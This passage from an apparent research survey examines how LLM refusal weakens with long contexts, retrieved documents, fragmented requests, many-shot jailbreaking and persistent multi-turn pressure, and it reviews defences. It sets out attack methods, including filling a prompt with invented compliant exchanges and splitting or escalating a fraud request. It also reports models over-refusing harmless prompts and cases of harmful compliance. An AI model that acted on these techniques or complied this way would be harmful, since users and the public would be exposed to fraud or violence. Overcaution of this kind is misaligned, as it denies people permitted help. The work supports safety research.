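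Agents usually receive the request first, while the context is still fairly short, and can refuse it then. A great deal of tool output may follow, and this added text matters more if the harm becomes apparent only later, or if the agent has to respect a restriction that the user set at the start. The padding study doesn't quite capture either case, because it adds all the text before the agent takes its first step.

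### The share of the text that is harmful

A harmful passage can also be harder to detect in a long document because it makes up a smaller share of the input. The most detailed evidence concerns safety classifiers, separate models that label a prompt or reply safe or unsafe. Companies use them as a second safeguard around chat models.

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 classifiers on short harmful texts surrounded by harmless Wikipedia passages, with total lengths from 256 to 32,768 words. The average share of harmful texts they detected fell from 76.0% to 25.1%, with drops ranging from 15 points for the most robust classifier to 86 for the least robust. Accuracy on harmless texts fell by only about one point on average, so the classifiers had mostly shifted toward answering "safe" rather than becoming erratic.

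The researchers also filled the whole input with copies of the harmful text to separate the effect of length from that of dilution. Detection fell from 85.4% to 67.5%, about a third of the drop with harmless filler, so dilution probably accounts for most of the failure. This estimate is rough because repetition also gives a classifier many chances to detect the same harmful passage.

Attention offers a plausible mechanism. The weight that a token gives to token *i* is

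a_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j),

where s_i measures how well the two tokens match. The weights add up to 1, so every additional token takes some weight away from the others. In six classifiers that Chen and colleagues examined, the share of attention that reached the harmful passage at the moment of decision fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level as the text grew. The model's score for "unsafe" fell relative to its score for "safe" as well.

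The researchers then hid parts of the input. With only the harmful passage visible, the classifiers' detection rate rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. With only an equal amount of randomly chosen filler visible, it fell to 24.0%, so shortening the input did not help by itself.

This suggests cutting the input into pieces of 64 to 512 words, checking each one, and flagging the whole input if any piece is flagged. A version that adjusted the size of the pieces to the length of the input raised the six classifiers' scores by an average of 22 points across five tests. Checking each piece separately requires more computation and creates more chances for false alarms. It would also miss harm that becomes visible only when several pieces are combined.

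These classifier numbers shouldn't be applied to refusal in chat models, because a classifier has to judge the whole text without being told where to look, while a chat model has a request to answer. Most of the models Fu and colleagues tested still refused AdvBench requests, which are about a sentence long, inside 64,000 tokens of unrelated text. The final instruction pointed those models to the inserted passage, which probably protected them from much of the dilution.

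### Documents on the same subject

Lu and colleagues paired 400 of their instructions with random words, an unrelated document or the original document, all the same length. All four models were least safe with the original document. In a separate test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini lost most of their safety with the first 500 words of relevant text and changed little after that, while two Llama models kept getting worse as the text grew. The requirement for two safe answers may explain part of the initial drop, but it can't explain the differences between texts of equal length.

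Many products add relevant documents automatically. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, software searches a collection for passages related to the user's question and places them in the context. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, gave 11 models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without the five Wikipedia paragraphs that a search engine ranked highest. Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Only 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained a harmful answer, and several models became less safe even without one:

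| Model | Unsafe, no documents | Unsafe, safe documents | Unsafe, harmful documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Sometimes the models turned harmless information into harmful advice. For example, they used a passage about police tracking cars by GPS to give advice on using GPS to escape a pursuit. In other cases they added harmful details from their own knowledge, even though the prompt told them to use only the documents. Gemma's good result is misleading because Gemma also refused 22.2% of harmless questions when given documents, far more than any other model.

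The prompt with documents also told the models to answer from them, so the instructions changed along with the text. An and colleagues suspect this matters because safety training contains few requests to synthesize sources. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) has the same problem in its comparison of models without retrieval to agents that searched Wikipedia or the web. On one set of harmful requests, Llama 3.2 3B refused 82% without retrieval and 65% with Wikipedia. Most of the drop occurred with a single retrieved document, and letting the agent search four times, for up to ten documents each time, reduced refusals only a little more. Length was evidently not the main cause, but the instructions to search and answer could have been.

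Unrelated documents are a useful control because the model gets the same kind of prompt and only the document's subject changes. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) asked eight open models to fetch a specified web page and then carry out a harmful request "based on the content". A judge rated the answers from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The average was 1.80 with no page and 1.72 with an unrelated one, so neither the wording nor the extra text was enough to weaken refusal. The average rose to 2.91 with pages that directly helped with the request.

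The rating rose to 2.25 even with relevant pages that argued or warned against the harmful act. In one case, a page on emergency procedures for fire wardens led Qwen2.5-14B to write a detailed bomb threat that it had refused to write without the page. The harmful details in such answers were often missing from the page, and masking words related to the subject restored refusal. The researchers therefore think that a relevant page activates harmful knowledge the model already has. Most of the effect didn't depend on fetching the page with a tool. Averaged over all relevant pages, the rating was 2.66 when the model fetched the page and 2.47 when the researchers pasted the same text into the prompt.

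Warning pages had a much smaller effect on most of the closed models tested. The average rating rose by less than 0.1 for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, but by 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, found less harm from relevant text alone than Nawal and colleagues did. They asked five open models 346 harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. All five gave the most unsafe answers when the documents included the answer. Llama-3.1-8B gave the correct harmful answer 6.4% of the time with no documents and 41.3% of the time with a document containing it. When the documents covered the same subject but lacked the answer, only Qwen2.5-7B became much less safe than with no documents. The two studies may differ because these questions ask for specific facts, which a model can't supply if it doesn't know them, whereas it can write a bomb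 threat without any source.

All five models were safest with random documents, partly because they refused when the documents lacked the requested information. When asked about a method for causing fatal car accidents, Phi-4 replied that the documents covered gardening and didn't mention the method. With no documents, it had refused because the request was harmful. A refusal for lack of information offers little protection, because the model may comply once a search finds the right page. The unrelated pages in Nawal and colleagues' experiment may have kept harm low partly in the same way.

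### Aims the model has to infer

In the experiments so far, the user stated the harmful request outright. Fu and colleagues also split their 100 requests into fragments, none of which contained the whole request, and scattered them through the books. The simplest version had two fragments, such as an action without a target and the target without the action. Another had three fragments that the model had to connect in order. The hardest had four, and the model had to infer an unstated idea that linked them. The neutral final instruction stayed the same. The table gives the average share of safe responses across the 15 models:

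| How the request appears | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in full | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Two fragments | 60% | 46% | 45% |
| Chain of three fragments | 54% | 43% | 41% |
| Four fragments with an unstated link | 52% | 40% | 40% |

Splitting the request into fragments lowered safety by 40 to 48 points with no other text added. Increasing the length to 64,000 tokens lowered it by another 12 to 15 points, compared with 5 points for requests stated in full. The drop from added length varied widely between models. Averaged over the three kinds of fragments, GPT-5.2 fell from 85% safe with no added text to 78% at 64,000 tokens, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 81% to 52%.

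Confusion doesn't explain these failures, because a model has to put the fragments together to fulfill the request. The researchers also built harmless requests with the same structure, and when these were fragmented, GPT-oss-20b reconstructed at least 95% of them at every length. With four fragments in 64,000 tokens, it reconstructed all the harmless requests but responded safely to only 40% of the harmful ones.

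More reasoning made safe responses much more common. With 64,000-token inputs, GPT-oss-120b responded safely 12% of the time at low reasoning effort, 40% at medium and 63% at high. The researchers also read GPT-oss-20b's reasoning on 16,000-token inputs and found that it failed to identify the aim as harmful in 72.7% of cases at low effort and 13.0% at high effort. The models seem to have focused mainly on piecing the fragments together, and with little reasoning they often did so without considering what the result was for. This fits the idea that refusal depends partly on how a request looks, because the harmful request never appears in the text in its familiar form.

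Safety training designed for reasoning models improved the results without closing the gap. Fu and colleagues tested a small reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, along with two versions of it trained by published methods called SafePATH and STAR-1. They measured over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts:

| Model | Safe, request stated in full | Safe, request inferred | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
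| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 72.0% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
| With SafePATH | 100% | 82.3% | 41.2% |
| With STAR-1 | 100% | 55.0% | 36.4% |

Both trained versions would have scored perfectly on a test with only explicit requests. Some of their improvement on inferred requests may reflect a general reluctance to answer. The over-refusal test used ordinary prompts instead of harmless aims split into fragments, so it doesn't show how well these models distinguish harmless aims from harmful ones when they have to infer them. STAR-1 produced a model that refused more than a third of harmless prompts but still fulfilled 45% of the harmful requests it had to piece together.

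## Many examples of bad behavior in one prompt

A long prompt can also weaken refusal by including many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Language models pick up patterns from their context. Given a list of English words with their French translations, for instance, a model will translate the next word without any change to its weights. This ability is called *in-context learning*, and each example exchange in the prompt is called a *shot*. Developers often use in-context learning to show a model what they want.

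In-context learning also works for behavior that developers don't want. Someone who wants the fraudulent bank letter could first fill the prompt with 200 invented exchanges in which the assistant writes scam messages. These examples make another scam message more likely, while safety fine-tuning makes a refusal more likely. The outcome depends largely on the number of examples.

### From five examples to 256

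Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) studied this attack in detail in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*. They used a model without safety training to write hundreds of harmful questions and answers, arranged them in random order as a dialogue, and added a new request at the end. They then sent the whole dialogue to the target model as a single prompt. This required a programming interface, because ordinary chat products didn't let users insert an invented history.

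Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0, a 2023 model from Anthropic. The attack never worked with 5 shots but worked consistently with 256 on tasks ranging from insulting the user to producing violent or deceitful content. The rate of harmful answers to malicious requests was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens.

The examples didn't have to cover the subject of the final request to work. When the request involved deception, examples about discrimination alone had no effect, but a mix of every category except deception worked as well as examples of deception. This may be because varied examples teach the model that the assistant answers everything, while narrow ones teach it only that the assistant answers requests on one subject.

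Even harmless examples can weaken refusal. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) describes prompts that repeat a single question and answer many times, and Llama models were especially vulnerable when the repeated pair was safe. Copying harmful behavior therefore can't fully explain the effect, at least for these models. A repeated safe answer still shows an assistant that answers every time. The added length may also matter, although long unrelated prose had little effect in Fu and colleagues' tests.

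### The power law

Anil and colleagues measured the probability of particular harmful answers as well as how often the model gave them, because the probability starts to change long before the first harmful answer appears. It followed a power law over a wide range of prompt lengths:

−E[log P(harmful answer | n shots)] = C·n^(−a) + K.

The left side is the average negative log-probability of a harmful answer, so it falls as harmful answers become more likely. K is the floor it approaches as examples are added, C is its height above K after one example, and a is the rate at which further examples reduce it. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, where C sets the line's height and a sets its slope.

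Suppose, purely for illustration, that K = 0 and that a model starts to comply when the left side falls to 1. Solving C·n^(−a) = 1 gives n = C^(1/a):

| C | a | Shots needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 400 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 10,000 |

Doubling C raises the number of shots the attack needs from 100 to 400, while halving the exponent a raises it to 10,000. If each shot takes about 270 tokens, as the longest prompts in the paper suggest, 400 shots take 108,000 tokens. Many models accept a prompt that long, but few accept the 2.7 million tokens that 10,000 shots take. If a were zero, extra shots would have no effect.

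Raising K above the threshold would also stop the attack at any length. *In-Context Learning, Can It Break Safety?* (Xhonneux, 2024) found a plateau of this kind in Llama models. Harmful examples made harmful answers more likely, but only up to a point, and the models stayed safe even with a very large number of examples. The same attack worked on two other small models, Vicuna-7B and Starling-7B.

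Similar power laws held for ordinary tasks such as trivia and logic questions, which suggests that the attack relies on normal in-context learning. Anil and colleagues offer a simplified model of how such a curve could arise, in which one part of the network averages a vector from each of the n examples and the rest uses this average to write the answer. As n grows, the average approaches a fixed value, and its random error changes the expected probability of a harmful answer by an amount proportional to 1/n, so the probability approaches its limit as a power law with an exponent of 1. The paper does not establish whether real models work this way. If they do, a defense that blocks the attack could also damage a useful ability. The larger models in the Claude 2.0 family also had larger exponents, so they learned the bad behavior from fewer examples.

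Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat the competition between training and examples as a change of belief. Training gives the model a starting belief about how to behave, and each example is evidence for a different behavior. After n examples, the log odds of the new behavior are

b + g·n^(1−d),

where b is the starting value, g is the weight of the evidence, and d reduces the effect of later examples. For behavior that training discourages, b is negative, and the new behavior becomes more likely than not at n = (−b/g)^(1/(1−d)). The researchers tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with yes-or-no questions about traits such as narcissism. They also shifted the starting value directly, by adding a vector to the model's activations. The formula's predictions of where the behavior would flip had a correlation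 of 0.97 with the actual results.

Under this formula, the probability follows an S-shaped curve, so a model can seem safe through dozens of examples and then change quickly. A developer who stopped testing at 30 shots after seeing no harmful answers could miss this change.

### What standard safety training changes

Anil and colleagues tracked the power law during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both kinds of training raised the intercept C, meaning that harmful answers were less likely to begin with. But they left a essentially unchanged, so further examples still eroded that protection at the same rate. One figure caption says that the two kinds of training "decrease the intercept", but the main text and the charts show a rise.

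Anil and colleagues grant that a high enough C might suffice for a model with a fixed length limit, but they point out that an attacker can lower C again by combining the examples with another jailbreak. When they also told the model to begin its answers with an enthusiastic phrase, harmful answers became more likely at every length they tested.

Swapping the "user" and "assistant" labels, translating them, or replacing them with "Question" and "Answer" also changed the intercept but not the slope. These changes seemed to make the attack stronger, perhaps because the new formats were further from the safety training data. That would fit the template dependence seen in short chats. The model also learns an unfamiliar format as it reads. When the researchers used "banana" and "orange" as labels, its internal representations of those words came to resemble those of the real labels within the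 first few exchanges.

### Training on the attack itself

An obvious remedy is to include these attacks in the safety data. Anil and colleagues trained a model on prompts with one to ten shots, covering every combination of harmful and harmless example questions, example answers and final requests. The correct final answer was always harmless. They then tested the model with up to 30 shots. C rose again, but a barely changed. The model learned the harmless answers so well that harmless examples no longer made them more likely, but harmful examples still increased the likelihood of harmful answers about as effectively as before.

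Reinforcement learning gave much the same result. A smaller Claude 2.0 model received prompts with up to ten shots, and a reward model penalized its harmful answers. Using the attack in as many as half of the training prompts made no qualitative difference.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. (Nina Panickssery worked on both papers.) They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 examples. The attack examples contained 8 to 65 shots in which the assistant answered harmful questions or insulted the user, followed by a correct final answer. Half of the attack examples used the model's real role tokens, and half used invented labels inside the user's message. The rest of the training data was number puzzles that the model could solve only by learning from examples in the prompt, and ordinary conversations of up to 40 exchanges.

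The table shows the share of final answers that two judge models considered appropriate after the longest attacks, which had 28 shots for the third set of harmful requests and 48 for the others:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, first set | 54–56% | 98% |
| Harmful requests, second set | 71% | 99% |
| Harmful requests, third set | 78–79% | 96% |
| Insults | 3–4% | 97–100% |

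The second and third sets came from sources the researchers hadn't used for training. After training, the slope was close to zero or slightly reversed on every test except the first set, where more examples still made harmful answers somewhat more likely.

The side effects were small. The model refused fewer harmless requests than before, did equally well on a task requiring in-context learning, and scored about the same on a standard conversation test. But in direct comparisons, judges preferred the original model's replies in long, ordinary conversations, apparently because the trained model gave fewer explanations and lists.

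The two training experiments differ in several ways:

| | Anil and colleagues | Ackerman and Panickssery |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 2.0 family | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Shots in training | 1–10 | 8–65 |
| Shots in testing | Up to 30 | Up to 48 |
| Supervised training data | Up to about 1 billion tokens | About 4,000 examples |
| Slope after training | Largely unchanged | Near zero on three of four tests |

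The amount of data can't explain the better result. Ackerman and Panickssery's examples had to fit within 8,192 tokens, so all 4,000 together contained at most about 33 million tokens. The range of prompt lengths tested is a more plausible explanation. Ackerman and Panickssery tested their model on prompts no longer than those in its training data, while Anil and colleagues tested up to three times the trained number of shots. But Anil and colleagues don't report a flatter slope below ten shots either, so the range may not fully explain the difference.

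Ackerman and Panickssery credit the invented labels, and report that the trained model did not generalize beyond its training set without them. Varied labels may have kept the model from learning to resist only one form of the attack. Model size could also matter, since an 8-billion-parameter model is probably weaker at in-context learning. Invented labels alone made the attack much less effective on the untrained Llama model, and the researchers suspect that the model had trouble parsing them. Training one model on both ranges of shots, with and without invented labels, would help distinguish between these explanations.

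It is also unclear whether the flatter slope holds for much longer prompts. For the first set of harmful requests, Ackerman and Panickssery project that attacks would start to work again at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. They consider this too long for the model, whose limit they give as 8,192 tokens, but Llama 3.1 models accept up to 128,000.

### Llama 3's safety data

Meta had already added this kind of training to a production model. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the fine-tuning data included safe answers that followed unsafe examples in the same context. Meta reports that this neutralized even 256-shot attacks, with little or no increase in false refusals. The paper doesn't report the number of examples, their lengths, or the slope.

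Outside tests of the 8-billion-parameter version are less reassuring. Ackerman and Panickssery started from Meta's finished chat model, which gave inappropriate answers to 21% to 46% of harmful requests after 28 to 48 shots. Meta's published results are for the 405-billion-parameter version, so the training may have worked better at that size. Meta's test may also have been easier, because its final request was unrelated to the earlier ones, while Ackerman and Panickssery drew all the requests from the same dataset.

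### One refusal at the end

A 2026 defense leaves the model's weights alone and adds one example of good behavior to the prompt. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, appended a fixed harmful request and its refusal after whatever the user had sent. They call the method SafeEnd. The position of the example made an enormous difference to the success rate of 32-shot attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, measured on two sets of harmful requests:

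| Position of the refusal example | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 63.5% | 74.8% |
| Before the harmful examples | 58.0% | 69.0% |
| Among them | 42.5% | 51.2% |
| After the final request | 4.2% | 4.5% |

With the refusal at the end, the attack succeeded at most 4.2% of the time at 32 to 256 shots. Anil and colleagues had found a similar pattern on Claude 2.0. Twenty refusals at the start of a 205-shot prompt lowered the success rate only from 61% to 54%, while a written warning both before and after the prompt lowered it to 2%. Since text near the end can restore refusal, the harmful examples probably override the trained behavior temporarily rather than erase it.

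Chen and colleagues argue that the attack works like temporary fine-tuning, in which each example acts like a small training step on harmful data and the added refusal acts like a step in the opposite direction. They found that a harmful request's internal representation moved steadily from a region associated with harmful prompts to one associated with harmless prompts as the number of examples rose from 1 to 16. Their mathematical argument is weaker than these measurements because it assumes that the examples act as a small training update, and works out how that update would move the activations, without establishing that the model performs one.

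Another problem with the explanation of the defense is that these models process text from left to right, so words placed after the request can't change how the model has already represented it. The refusal must instead affect what comes next, and may work simply because it is the most recent example of how the assistant behaves.

SafeEnd had little effect on ordinary use. Llama's over-refusal rate rose from 9.0% to 9.2% on one test and from 8.0% to 8.4% on another. These tests apparently didn't put a long series of harmful examples before each request, so they don't show whether the model would still help when an attack prompt ends with a harmless request that resembles a harmful one.

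The larger commercial models in the study were much more resistant, even without any added defense. On HarmBench requests, 32-shot attacks succeeded 10.2% of the time against GPT-4o and 10.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, although attacks that escalated over several turns worked far better. More examples raised the success rates against Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, but only to 10.7% and 12.1% at 256 shots.

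### Bad examples and 2026 models

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested models from 2026 and measured how often their answers showed broad misalignment, rather than how often they refused. An example of such misalignment was urging a lonely person who had moved abroad to cut off their social support. The prompt contained eight examples of reckless advice about finance or extreme sports, followed by questions that were mostly on other subjects. The advice appeared as the assistant's own past answers in one version and, in the same words, as documents to consult in the other.

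Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers 30 to 32 percentage points more often when the advice came from the assistant than when it came from documents, where the rate stayed below 1%. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller gap of about 11 points for financial advice, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no gap. Several open Qwen and Mistral models had no consistent gap even with 128 examples, and most of them refused or became incoherent.

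More examples didn't always strengthen the effect. For financial advice, Gemini's gap was largest with two to eight examples and shrank in longer prompts as the model refused more often. Claude 2.0 showed the opposite pattern, possibly because newer models can more easily recognize a long run of bad examples. The study measured answers to harmless questions, so it doesn't show whether these models would refuse a harmful request after 256 examples of compliance.

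In Liu and colleagues' tests of prompt format, harmful examples had the most effect when the prompt presented them as behavior to continue. The question-and-answer layout had no effect when a label presented the exchanges as negative examples or as cases involving other people. Asking Gemini to continue in the same style raised its rate of misaligned answers from 3.9% to 52.3% when the examples were a log of assistant answers, and from 0% to 68.0% when they were documents. The same instruction had no effect when the examples were safe.

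The source of the text also mattered for some models. When told to continue the pattern, Gemini followed bad advice from past assistant messages and from tool results equally often. Grok gave misaligned answers 35.2% of the time when the financial advice came from assistant messages, but less than 2% of the time when it came from tool results. In a separate experiment, prompts that told the model to continue the pattern produced misaligned answers 40% to 56% of the time. Adding a system message from the developer that marked the examples as untrusted evidence reduced misaligned answers to 0 out of 105 in each of four tests.

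## Conversations of many turns

In a real conversation, the model generates the earlier assistant replies, whereas in a many-shot attack the user makes them up. If someone asks for the fraudulent bank letter at turn 30, the context already contains 29 of the model's own replies, which may affect its answer in ways that 29 pages of a document would not.

### What turns add to length

A model's earlier answers are evidence of how the assistant in this conversation behaves, and models tend to continue in the same way. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) showed this with simple arithmetic in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its value in a list and added the value to a running total. They then edited the chat history so that a chosen share of the model's past answers was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model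 was at turn 100. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy also fell as the errors increased, so length alone does not explain their decline.

Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the right answer instead of the most likely continuation, and the software removes their old reasoning from the history, so they start each turn fresh. Adding numbers is very different from refusing, but the same tendency could make a model that has partly helped with a harmful request more likely to help further. This would resemble the many-shot power law, except that the examples would be the model's own earlier responses instead of invented ones.

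A user can also escalate in small steps. The bank letter might begin as a polite notice about a new type of account. The user then asks the model to make it more urgent, address it to a pensioner and add an account number at the end. Each request is a minor edit to text the model has already written. If the model's refusals depend mainly on wording, it may comply throughout because no single request resembles the fraud it was trained to refuse.

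Early instructions also lose influence as a conversation grows. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) told seven models to play fictional characters, such as the computer HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, through dialogues of more than 100 rounds. Some dialogues were interviews with the character, and others were ordinary requests for recipes or travel plans. The models gradually became less faithful to their characters in both, and faster with the ordinary requests. This happened even though the longest dialogues fit comfortably within the models' length limits.

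In this case, the fading made the models safer. With no dialogue first, the models complied with more harmful requests in character than out of character. As the preceding dialogue grew longer, their refusal rate rose toward the rate without a character. More than 100 harmless rounds didn't weaken refusal in these models. This suggests that a safety rule found only in the system prompt is more likely to fade than a refusal trained into the model's weights.

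*SafeMT* (2025), a benchmark for models that accept images, found that harmful answers were more common in dialogues with more turns. Models were also more likely to give harmful answers after they had described a sensitive image themselves. Reminders of the safety policy during the dialogue helped.

### A user who keeps asking

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) measured how often models stay safe when a user keeps pursuing the same goal, including after the first unsafe answer. Much of the research on harmful conversations instead looks for the most effective attack. Salmani and Lewis tested three open models on two harmful requests, one for medical advice that should come from a professional, such as medication doses, and one for information about building weapons. A second copy of each model played the user, with instructions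 to persist. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, labeled every message safe or unsafe.

For short conversations, the researchers built ten complete trees for each model and request. Each tree started with the opening request at depth 0. The assistant wrote two alternative replies at depth 1, the simulated user wrote two responses to each of them at depth 2, and so on. The number of messages doubles at each level, so depth 11, which holds the assistant's sixth reply, has 2^11 = 2,048 messages. Deeper trees would have been impractically large, so the researchers also ran 2,500 unbranched conversations for each model and request, up to depth 101, the assistant's 51st reply.

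In one Llama tree for the medical request, the share of safe replies fell from nearly all to about 45% at depth 11. The averages for all the models were similar:

| Model and request | Safe, first reply | Safe, depth 11 | Safe, depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
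| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the loss came early. Averaged over the six rows, the share of safe replies fell by 47 points between the first and sixth replies and by another 19 points over the next 45 replies. The starting rates are rough because each tree has only two first replies. A starting rate of 85% probably means 17 safe replies out of 20.

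A decline like this can occur even if the model doesn't become more willing to give in as the conversation goes on. Suppose a model has an 11% chance of giving in at each reply and never returns to refusing once it does. Its sixth reply would be safe about half the time (0.89^6 ≈ 0.50). Its 51st reply would almost never be safe, but the real models still gave safe replies 15% to 44% of the time at that point. They must therefore have sometimes recovered or become less likely to give in. Salmani and Lewis recommend that evaluations report the time to the first unsafe answer and the rate of recovery, which would help distinguish these possibilities.

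Salmani and Lewis also found that, in the long conversations, the simulated users' messages generally became safer while the assistant's replies became less safe. The difference was clearest after depths 30 to 40, where the share of safe user messages stayed near or above 50% for much of the remaining conversation. If the assistant had responded only to the latest message, its replies should have become safer again. They think that earlier requests, partial concessions and unsafe replies may have led it to keep responding unsafely.

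They caution that this does not show that accumulated context is the only cause. A message that the classifier labels safe can still pursue a harmful goal. For instance, once the assistant has started to help, the user may only need to ask what comes next. The number of turns, the user's messages and the assistant's replies also change together, and models generally tend to give way when users pressure them.

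The study has no matched harmless cases for comparison, and it relies on a single classifier, which the hostile conversation may have influenced. It shows that persistence can overcome refusal, but it tested only two requests and three fairly small models, so it provides little evidence of how often this happens with the strongest models of 2026.

### What OpenAI reported and changed

OpenAI acknowledged a similar problem in ChatGPT in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025). The company said that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period, it might give an answer that violates its safeguards. OpenAI gave no failure rates and didn't explain the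 cause.

A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced a plan to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models. By late October, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company had updated the default model, begun rerouting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and added reminders to take breaks. It had also built a test from long conversations chosen because models were likely to fail in them. OpenAI estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in longer conversations. It published no figure for the same requests in short chats, so the refusal gap between short and long chats is unknown.

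The next major change dealt with requests that look ordinary unless the model connects them with signs of distress or harmful intent from much earlier. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) described new training to make these connections. The company also introduced *safety summaries*, short notes that carry serious safety concerns from one conversation to another for a limited time.

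In OpenAI's tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so these figures are hard to interpret. It also found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without the summaries, which is some evidence that the model did not become more cautious in general.

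### Drift in the assistant's character

Some of these failures may happen because the model gradually stops acting like the assistant it was trained to be. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for signs of this in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a jester, and recorded its average activations in each role. They then subtracted the average over the roles from the average for the model's ordinary behavior, and called the resulting direction the *Assistant Axis*. A model's position along this axis indicates how closely its current activations resemble those of its usual character.

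Other models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to their usual character when discussing coding or writing, but moved well away from it when users discussed emotional problems as if in therapy or pressed them about the nature of AI. In one case study, Llama moved so far that it eventually encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

The model's position on the axis depended more on the content of each message than on a slow accumulation of drift. The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in that position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. The conversations apparently moved toward subjects that draw the model out of character, and the model's position followed. *Persistent Personas?* similarly found that neutral tasks brought models back toward their usual behavior.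 The history can still matter indirectly, because the latest message depends on the earlier conversation.

Lu and colleagues tested how the axis relates to safety by asking Qwen to play a role in the first turn and sending a harmful request in the second. Qwen gave harmful answers more often when its first reply was further from the assistant's usual position, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Harmful answers rarely followed replies near the assistant end. The role also mattered, since "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant but "demon" led to more harmful answers.

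The researchers also tested a way to keep a model in character, called *activation capping*. At selected layers, they replaced the activations *h* with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where *v* is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is a minimum position. If the model is already above τ, nothing changes. If it is below, the formula moves it up to τ. Capping reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks that assign the model a role by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four capability tests. The evidence that it helps in long conversations comes only from case studies.

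### Getting lost without any harmful request

Models also become worse at ordinary work when the instructions arrive over several turns. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 tasks, including programming, arithmetic and summarization, into pieces. In one problem, the user first asks how long a boy needs to prepare for a snowball fight, and only later mentions how many snowballs he makes per hour and how many melt. The researchers gave fifteen models each task in three formats: the original, a single message listing all the pieces, and one piece per turn.

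The single message preserved 95.1% of the original performance, so the rewording lowered performance only slightly. Spreading the pieces over several turns reduced performance by an average of 39%. Even two turns caused a clear loss. The two reasoning models did no better than the others.

The models kept most of their ability. Laban and colleagues ran every task ten times and used the 90th-percentile score as a measure of what a model could do on a good run. That score fell by only 16%, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. Models often guessed at missing details, gave a full answer too early and kept relying on it after the user supplied information that contradicted it. When the user repeated all the details in a final message, GPT-4o's average score rose from 59.1 to 76.6, still well below the 90.9 it scored when it received them in a single message with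 no earlier conversation.

These models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may lose less. But the result matters for measuring safety, because a model that can't combine the user's messages properly may fail to detect that they add up to fraud. Its refusal rate would then fall even if it were no more likely to help with fraud it recognized. Testing a matching harmless request, split over the same turns, helps to show whether safety or general competence has declined. If the model writes the branch manager's genuine letter as well as before but also starts to write the fraudulent one, its safety has declined. If both letters are confused, a general loss of competence is probably part of the reason.

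This kind of confusion explains Salmani and Lewis's results less well, because their users stated the harmful goal in the first message, so the assistant didn't have to piece it together. Unreliability could still have contributed, and it does more damage to safety than to ordinary work, since a persistent user needs only one harmful reply.

### The same text as one message or many turns

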